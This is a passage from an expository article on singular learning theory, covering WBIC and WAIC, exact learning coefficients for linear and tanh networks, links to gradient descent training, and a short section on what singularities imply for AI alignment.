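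WBIC = the posterior average of nLₙ(w) at β = 1/log n

At n = 500 this β is 0.16, so the posterior is much more spread out than the ordinary one. The same calculation gives an estimate of λ, because the averages at two temperatures β₁ and β₂ differ by about λ(1/β₁ − 1/β₂). Reweighting the samples from one temperature gives the average at the other.

Watanabe tried both on reduced rank regression with six inputs, six outputs and a true rank of 3, using 100 data sets of 500 samples. For the model of rank 6, WBIC averaged about 88 (again measured from the loss of the true distribution), compared with about 87 from the theoretical formula and about 95 from BIC. The estimate of λ averaged about 16.5, and the true value is 17.

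BIC is this close only because it is computed with 36 parameters, the number left after removing the redundancy between the two matrices. With all 72 weights, it would be about 207.

WBIC was lowest at rank 3 for every data set. Average BIC was also lowest at rank 3, so the experiment shows that WBIC approximates the free energy better than BIC does, but not that it selects the rank better. Ranks 1 and 2 were easy to rule out, since even rank 2 scored about 3,000 worse than rank 3.

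A smaller penalty makes selection harder in one respect. Going from rank 3 to rank 4 raises BIC's penalty by 2.5 log n, or 15.5, but the theoretical penalty by only 1.5 log n − log log n, or 7.5. In the 2012 preprint, Watanabe acknowledges that this weakens consistency in model selection, and recommends Jeffreys' prior if the aim is to find a true model of finite size. If no finite model is true, Watanabe regards the smaller penalty as an advantage, because it permits a larger model with a lower generalization error.

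### Noise, bias and vague priors

WBIC differs from the free energy by a random term of order √(log n), whereas BIC in a regular model is off by a bounded amount. This happens because a typical parameter at β = 1/log n has nK of about λ log n, and the noise in its training loss grows like the square root of that. The random term averages zero and slowly becomes small relative to λ log n.

The noise cancels completely in models with what Watanabe calls odd parity, where the posterior covers both sides of the set of best parameters evenly enough for opposite errors to offset each other. Regular models and reduced rank regression both have odd parity, so the 2013 experiment tested WBIC where this problem doesn't arise. The three-parameter loss with λ = 3/4 from the previous section has even parity.

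Friel, McKeone and colleagues (2017), in *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, also found that WBIC tends to overestimate the marginal likelihood and so underestimate the free energy. One of their tests was a logistic regression predicting diabetes in 532 women. With a vague prior, WBIC gave a free energy of 251.5, while a Laplace approximation gave 257.3. For a second model with one more predictor, the figures were 253.5 and 259.9. Most of the error cancels when the two models are compared, but the estimated ratio of marginal likelihoods was still 9.3, against a benchmark of 14.

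In the normal model with an unknown mean, which Friel and colleagues solve exactly, WBIC can fall well below the free energy when the prior is vague. Suppose n = 50 and the prior is centred on the sample mean. With a prior variance of 1, the free energy exceeds the lowest training loss by 1.97 and WBIC exceeds it by 1.81. With a prior variance of 1,000, the free energy exceeds it by 5.41 and WBIC by 1.96. A wider prior has a lower density near the best parameter, which increases the bounded remainder in the free energy but barely changes WBIC.

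Friel and colleagues therefore suggest unit information priors, which carry as much information as one observation. With such priors, WBIC matched the best methods on the diabetes data to two decimal places, but the exactly solved normal model is better evidence for their advice. The prior covariance they print is (XᵀX)⁻¹/n, where X is the matrix of predictors, which makes the prior thousands of times narrower than the likelihood. The likelihood is then almost constant across the prior, so any temperature would give nearly the same answer.

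Imai's *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) identified part of the bias. On average, WBIC is lower than nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n by the singular fluctuation ν at β = 1/log n. The samples used for WBIC also give an estimate of ν, so the correction needs no further sampling. For a two-component normal mixture fitted to 200 samples from one component, direct Monte Carlo integration gave an average free energy of 288.84. WBIC gave 287.81, and the correction raised this to 288.40, removing more than half of the error. The correction does not help much with vague priors. In the normal example with variance 1,000, it would add only about 0.5 to a figure that is 3.45 too low.

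### Using known thresholds instead

In *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013), Mathias Drton and Martyn Plummer instead use theoretical values of λ where they exist. They describe the difficulty as circular reasoning, because the penalty for a model depends on the truth, which is what model selection is meant to find. Their criterion, sBIC, assumes that the truth lies in one of the candidate models. For each model i and each smaller model j that might contain the truth, the theorem gives an approximate marginal likelihood. sBIC averages these over j, weighted by the posterior probability of each j. Those probabilities depend on the marginal likelihoods, so Drton and Plummer solve for both together. They start from the smallest model and, at each step, solve a quadratic equation that has one positive solution.

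The error of sBIC stays bounded as n grows, without WBIC's √(log n) term. However, sBIC requires known values of λ and m for every pair of models. Robert and Rousseau (2016) object in *Some comments about A Bayesian criterion for singular models* that this limits the problems it can handle. Drton and Plummer address this by using an upper bound for λ where the exact value is unknown and setting m to 1.

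Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, proposes estimating λ by simulation instead. The gamma distribution of nK has variance λ/β², so β² times the posterior variance of nLₙ(w) estimates λ. For the normal mixture above, where λ is 3/4, the estimate averaged 0.835 with 50 samples and 0.764 with 1,000. The main argument for WBIC is still that it needs neither the table of thresholds nor the assumption that one candidate is true.

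### Cross-validation in practice

The main alternative to WAIC for prediction is cross-validation. Fitting n separate posteriors takes a lot of computation, but importance sampling avoids this by reweighting the samples from the full posterior by 1/p(Xᵢ|w). The statisticians Andrew Gelman, Aki Vehtari and colleagues favour this version of cross-validation over WAIC in practice.

WAIC and leave-one-out cross-validation agree when no single observation has much influence on the posterior, but real data sets often contain observations that do. In a linear regression with noise variance 1 and a flat prior, the leverage h of a data point is the posterior variance of the regression line at that point, and it lies between 0 and 1. For a point with h = 0.4 that lies 2 units from the fitted line, the exact leave-one-out loss is 3.59 and WAIC's contribution is 3.28, omitting the same constant from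 both, so WAIC underestimates the loss at such points.

Importance sampling estimates the exact figure, but in this regression its weights have infinite variance once h reaches 1/2. Watanabe points out that a compact parameter set keeps such variances finite, though a finite variance can still be far too large for a few thousand samples. In practice, importance sampling has the advantage that a few enormous weights are easy to spot, whereas one bad term can go unnoticed in the single total from the standard WAIC formula.

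### An equation between the two criteria

WAIC uses the posterior at β = 1 and WBIC the one at β = 1/log n, so computing both normally takes two sampling runs. Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku (2025), in *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models*, derived a relation between their averages. They start from expansions of the training and generalization losses at any temperature, which Watanabe's 2018 textbook, *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics*, brings together with the rest of the theory. For WAIC at β = 1,

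n · E[WAIC] = E[WBIC] − λ(log n − 1) + ν(1/log n) + o(1)

where ν(1/log n) is the singular fluctuation at the WBIC temperature. Replacing λ with Imai's estimate and ν with half of βV gives an approximation to WAIC from the WBIC samples alone, which could halve the cost of sampling.

The saving reduces accuracy, which matters for choosing models. Imai's estimate has an error of order 1/√(log n), and the equation multiplies this error by log n. Hayashi and colleagues therefore put the error of the approximation to WAIC at order √(log n)/n. The part of WAIC that measures complexity is of order 1/n, so for large n the error can exceed the differences between models that WAIC is meant to detect. Hayashi and colleagues have not yet tested the approximation numerically.

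## 2005 to 2026: exact values for neural networks, and what they say about trained ones

sBIC depends on theoretical values of λ, and each of those values took a calculation of its own. For a network with many weights, finding the change of coordinates that Hironaka's theorem promises is rarely feasible by brute force. Existing mathematics was little help. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, points out that algebraic geometers have mostly studied the threshold over the complex numbers, where it cannot exceed 1. Over the real numbers it can.

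### Replacing K with simpler polynomials

The main tool is a rule for simplifying K before resolving it. Suppose K = f₁² + … + f_k². The f's generate an ideal, which is the set of all combinations c₁f₁ + … + c_k f_k with analytic functions as coefficients. If g₁, …, g_l generate the same ideal, then g₁² + … + g_l² has the same λ and m as K. On a compact parameter set the coefficients are bounded, so each sum of squares is at most a constant times the other, and constant factors don't change the exponent in the rate at which the volume shrinks.

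Take a network with one input, one output and two tanh hidden units, and let the true function be zero:

y = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x) + noise

Expanding the output in powers of x gives one coefficient for each odd power. Apart from constants, they are

s₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, s₃ = a₁b₁³ + a₂b₂³, s₅ = a₁b₁⁵ + a₂b₂⁵, …

There are infinitely many terms s₁, s₃, s₅, …, but s₅ = (b₁² + b₂²)s₃ − b₁²b₂²s₁, and the same recurrence gives all the later ones, so s₁² + s₃² can replace K. In the chart that determines λ, this sum becomes b⁶ times a positive factor, and the volume factor is |b|³. This gives λ = (3 + 1)/6 = 2/3, compared with 2 for half the parameter count.

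### Linear networks of any depth

In 2005 Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe found the exact λ and m of reduced rank regression for every choice of layer sizes and true rank. In 2024 Aoyagi did the same for deep linear networks, which multiply any number of weight matrices and have no nonlinear units.

Suppose that every layer has w units, the true map has rank r, and the network multiplies L matrices. Let e = w − r be the surplus width, and let a be the remainder on dividing e by L. Without bias terms, Aoyagi's formula then simplifies to

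λ = r(2w − r)/2 + [(L + 1)e² + a(L − a)] / (4L)

with m = a(L − a) + 1. The first term is half the number of free parameters in a w × w matrix of rank r, and the second is the cost of the surplus width. For width 6 and true rank 3, the first term is 13.5. With two matrices the second is (27 + 1)/8 = 3.5, which gives the 17 from Watanabe's 2013 experiment.

| Weight matrices | Half the number of weights | λ | m |
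|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 1 |
| 2 | 36 | 17 | 2 |
| 3 | 54 | 16.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 180 | 16.5 | 22 |

In Bayesian learning of a realizable truth, extra depth therefore adds no error to leading order. At n = 10,000, the network with ten matrices has an expected error of about 0.00165, compared with 0.018 for a regular model with 360 parameters.

All four networks compute the same functions, the linear maps from six inputs to six outputs. Depth only changes how much prior probability each map receives, with more going to maps of low rank. If the true map has full rank, λ is 18 at every depth. The leading term becomes a less accurate approximation of the penalty as m grows. For ten matrices at n = 10,000, the log log term subtracts about 47 from a leading term of 152.

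Aoyagi (2025) shows that including biases in every layer raises λ by only half the number of outputs, which is 3 here, because the output bias can absorb the effect of all the other biases.

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of the Fibers of the Multiplication Map*, found a simpler description of these values. In a deep linear network, λ is half the codimension of the set of exact solutions, where the codimension is the number of weights minus the dimension of the set. Three 6 × 6 matrices have 108 weights, and the solutions of rank 3 form a set of dimension 75, so λ is (108 − 75)/2 = 33/2. Half the codimension is in general an upper limit for λ, and Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call deep linear networks "mildly singular" because they reach it. The network with two tanh units is more singular, because its solutions have codimension 2 but its λ is 2/3, below the limit of 1.

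The values for linear networks also apply, under certain conditions, to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way of adjusting large networks. LoRA freezes a pretrained weight matrix and trains only a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. In *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026) treat the network as linear in that correction and show that λ equals the value for reduced rank regression, provided that every relevant low-rank change is detectable from the data. For a rank-8 correction to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix that needs no correction, λ is 16,376, about half of 32,768, the value given by halving the number of trained parameters. If the condition fails, λ also depends on the frozen layers.

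### Do these values explain double descent?

Aoyagi (2025) states that the values for deep linear networks explain double descent, but gives no derivation. In double descent, a network's test error first falls as the network grows, then rises to a peak near the size at which the network can just fit its training data, and then falls again. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues documented this pattern in deep networks in 2020.

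The formula has no such peak. For two matrices with six inputs, six outputs and true rank 3, λ is 13.5, 15, 16, 17, 17.5, 18 and 18 as the hidden width increases from 3 to 9, and it stays at 18 for larger widths. As depth increases, λ falls and then levels off. The ratio λ/n also shows no special behavior when the number of samples is close to the number of weights, which is roughly where the peak occurs.

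Aoyagi describes double descent as generalization error and training error falling together, but that is only its last phase. The fall in λ from one matrix to three fits the fall in generalization error. Training error also depends on the singular fluctuation ν, which the formula doesn't provide. The values explain why a larger network need not predict worse, but they don't explain the earlier phase of double descent, in which a medium-sized network does predict worse.

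### Networks with nonlinear units

Exact values are much scarcer for nonlinear networks. In 2012 Aoyagi and Kenji Nagata studied the polynomials that arise from one hidden layer, of which s₁ and s₃ above are a simple case. They obtained exact values under certain conditions and upper bounds otherwise. For one input, one output, H tanh units and a true function of zero, the exact value is

λ = (H + s² + s)/(4s + 2), where s is √H rounded down.

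A hundred hidden units give λ = 5, although the network has 200 weights.

Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, gives upper bounds for a wide range of analytic activation functions. When the true function is zero, the bound counts the monomials in the inputs whose degrees appear in the activation's Taylor series, once for each output. It counts them from the lowest degree up, until their degrees add up to the number of weights between the inputs and the hidden units, or until the count reaches the number of weights on the output side. λ is at most half the count. The paper interprets this as shopping on a budget, with the degrees as prices. With one input and one output, tanh has one monomial of each odd degree. For nine hidden units, the degrees 1, 3 and 5 add up to 9, so the count is three and the bound of 3/2 equals the exact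 value. With more inputs the bound can be too high. For the linear network with two matrices of width 6 and true rank 3, it gives 18 instead of 17.

ReLU units aren't analytic, but a ReLU network is linear within any region of inputs where the same units are active, so Aoyagi (2025) divides the inputs into such regions. With one hidden layer, λ is then a sum of values for deep linear networks, one for each group of hidden units. The result is exact, but the groups depend on the true network. For softmax, which turns outputs into probabilities, Aoyagi reduces the problem to a simpler one but doesn't give a value for λ. Adding a constant to every output leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the differences from the first output can replace the outputs.

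*A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (Watanabe, 2026) gives the largest worked example, a network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 tanh hidden units, where the true function is zero. If the input weights stay fixed at random values and only the output weights are trained, the model is regular and the generalization error is about 500,000/n. If both layers are trained, the number of trainable weights doubles to two million, but the error is at most about 13,737/n. This bound relies on none of the hidden units being needed to represent the true function.

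### When two regions compete

So far the truth has been realizable, and every best parameter has fitted it equally well. A large network usually has several regions of good parameters that differ both in loss and in λ. Watanabe's 2024 review divides the parameter space into such regions. If w_k is the best parameter in region k and λ_k is that region's threshold, then the free energy is approximately the smallest of the values

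nL(w_k) + λ_k log n

and the posterior concentrates on the region that attains it. Suppose region A has an excess loss of 0.01 and λ = 5, while region B has no excess loss and λ = 50. With few samples A has the lower free energy, because its penalty is smaller. B overtakes it when 0.01n exceeds 45 log n, near n = 48,600. The change is abrupt. The posterior goes from favouring A by 100 to 1 to favouring B by 100 to 1 within about 1,000 samples, although sampling noise can move the switch by a few thousand samples either way.

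B predicts better long before that. The expected errors are 0.01 + 5/n for A and 50/n for B, so B's is lower from about n = 4,500. At n = 20,000 the posterior is still concentrated in A, where the error is four times as high. The posterior moves to B only once B's lower errors at larger n have offset its much higher errors at small n. Watanabe remarks that the region with the lowest free energy is not the one with the lowest generalization error.

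### From Bayesian posteriors to gradient descent

People train large networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) rather than by sampling from a posterior. SGD repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a small random batch of data.

Watanabe argues that the theory is relevant to neural networks because of their structure. A network needs layers to approximate arbitrary functions, layers create singularities, and singularities lower both the free energy and the Bayesian generalization error. He therefore regards degeneracy as an advantage, and notes that the Hessian near trained weights has a rank far below the number of weights. Susan Wei, Daniel Murfet and colleagues made a similar case in *Deep learning is singular, and that's good* (2022). They argued that a normal distribution is an inappropriate approximation to a neural network's posterior, and that λ is the right measure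 of the network's complexity. They also called for further work to extend the theory to networks as people train them in practice.

Researchers have since applied the theory to individual trained networks by treating the region around a network's weights as a small Bayesian model. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), for example, uses a normal prior centred on the current weights and samples from the resulting posterior. The λ of such a region is called its local learning coefficient. It measures the region that SGD has reached, but doesn't explain why SGD reached it.

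Levine calls it "a central open question" whether the theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only "conjecturally related" to the stages of SGD training. One reason for doubt is that neural networks violate two conditions under which SGD approximates Bayesian inference, namely that its noise is equally strong in all directions and at all points, and that the loss is not degenerate. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes that SGD can get stuck along a degenerate direction where a Bayesian learner would not.

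Several results from 2026 narrow the gap. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies gradient descent with added noise of equal strength in every direction. On the arm of the cross K = a²b² where b is close to zero, noise keeps b fluctuating. Each fluctuation raises the loss more when a is large, so the gradient pushes a towards zero. The average push is proportional to 1/a, so it grows without limit near the centre, and the process ends up trapped there. In general, Larsson's calculation suggests that the weights drift along the set of minima towards lower λ, or towards higher m where λ is equal. Larsson derives this limiting motion but doesn't prove that the actual process converges to it.

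Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, calculate how long the same kind of dynamics stays in one region before crossing a barrier of height h into another. At a low noise level ε, the average time is proportional to

e^(h/ε) · ε^(λ − d/2) · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

At ε = 0.01, lowering λ by 1 or raising the barrier by 0.046 makes the stay about 100 times longer, so small differences in barrier height can outweigh differences in λ. Both results also assume uniform noise, which gives gradient descent a Bayesian posterior as its equilibrium, and this is much of what is in dispute. Wang and Zhu leave open the extension to the uneven noise of SGD.

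Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, prove that the rank of the Hessian at a minimum is at most twice the local λ. They also bound the number of distinguishable loss functions near an exact solution by an expression with 2λ in the exponent and no explicit dependence on the number of weights. Fewer distinguishable functions leave less room for overfitting, whatever the training method. The bound applies only above a fixed level of precision, and it doesn't show that SGD finds solutions with a low λ.

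In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues studied grokking, a delayed jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. They trained small networks with squared activations on addition modulo a prime number, and found that estimates of the local λ tracked the onset of generalization. In their interpretation, λ determines which solution is statistically preferable, while the training dynamics determine when the network reaches it. By their exact formula, λ at a typical solution is half the parameter count minus only ½ per hidden unit, so a much lower λ requires a special solution, such as one that uses fewer units.

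### Large networks and real tasks

Wang and Yang's objection to letting n grow with the model fixed applies fully to networks that have more weights than training samples. Watanabe concedes in the 2024 review that even a huge sample is far from infinite for a deep network, and leaves the limit of large networks to future work. The bound for wide networks partly answers the objection, because it requires n to be much larger than only the number of hidden units (10,000 in the example), not the number of weights (two million). But its remainder is small compared with 1/n only as n grows with the network fixed, and the theorem doesn't specify how large n has to be.

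Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), arguing that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalize. A Bayesian learner needs less data when λ is low at the truth, but the theorems do not explain why the functions that people want networks to learn should have a low λ. For example, Aoyagi's formula for ten matrices of width 6 gives a λ of 10.5 for a true map of rank 0, 16.5 for rank 3 and 18 for rank 6. The network therefore learns low-rank maps from fewer samples, but the formula does not show whether real tasks have low rank.

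A defender can reply that no theory derives good generalization from the model alone, and that λ replaces a vague preference for simplicity with a number for each possible true function. This reply works well for linear networks, where λ is known for every rank. It is weaker for nonlinear networks, because Watanabe's bound for wide networks assumes the true function is zero, and Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi consider it generally impossible to calculate λ exactly in realistic cases.

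### Consequences for AI alignment

Watanabe's 2024 review also discusses AI alignment, which it describes as AI working as its designer intended, and identifies three difficulties that singularities create.

The parameters of a singular model have no fixed meaning. In a classical model, each parameter has a definite role, so an engineer can inspect the fitted values to see why the model answers as it does. Watanabe argues that inspecting a singular model's parameters cannot establish whether the model has learned what its designer intended. This problem affects individual weights more than the network as a whole, since the product ab in the abx network still has a clear meaning.

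The prior is hard to choose for the same reason. Nobody can express knowledge about a task as a belief about a single weight, and using Jeffreys' prior loses the low generalization error that singularities provide. Watanabe recommends treating the prior as part of the model and testing it like any other part, for instance by penalizing large weights and setting the strength of the penalty by cross-validation.

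The remaining difficulty is that learning can change suddenly. Watanabe argues that jumps like the one from region A to region B make it hard to tell whether something has gone wrong. In that example, the posterior still favours A by several thousand to one only 1,000 samples before the switch, so observing it then would give almost no warning.
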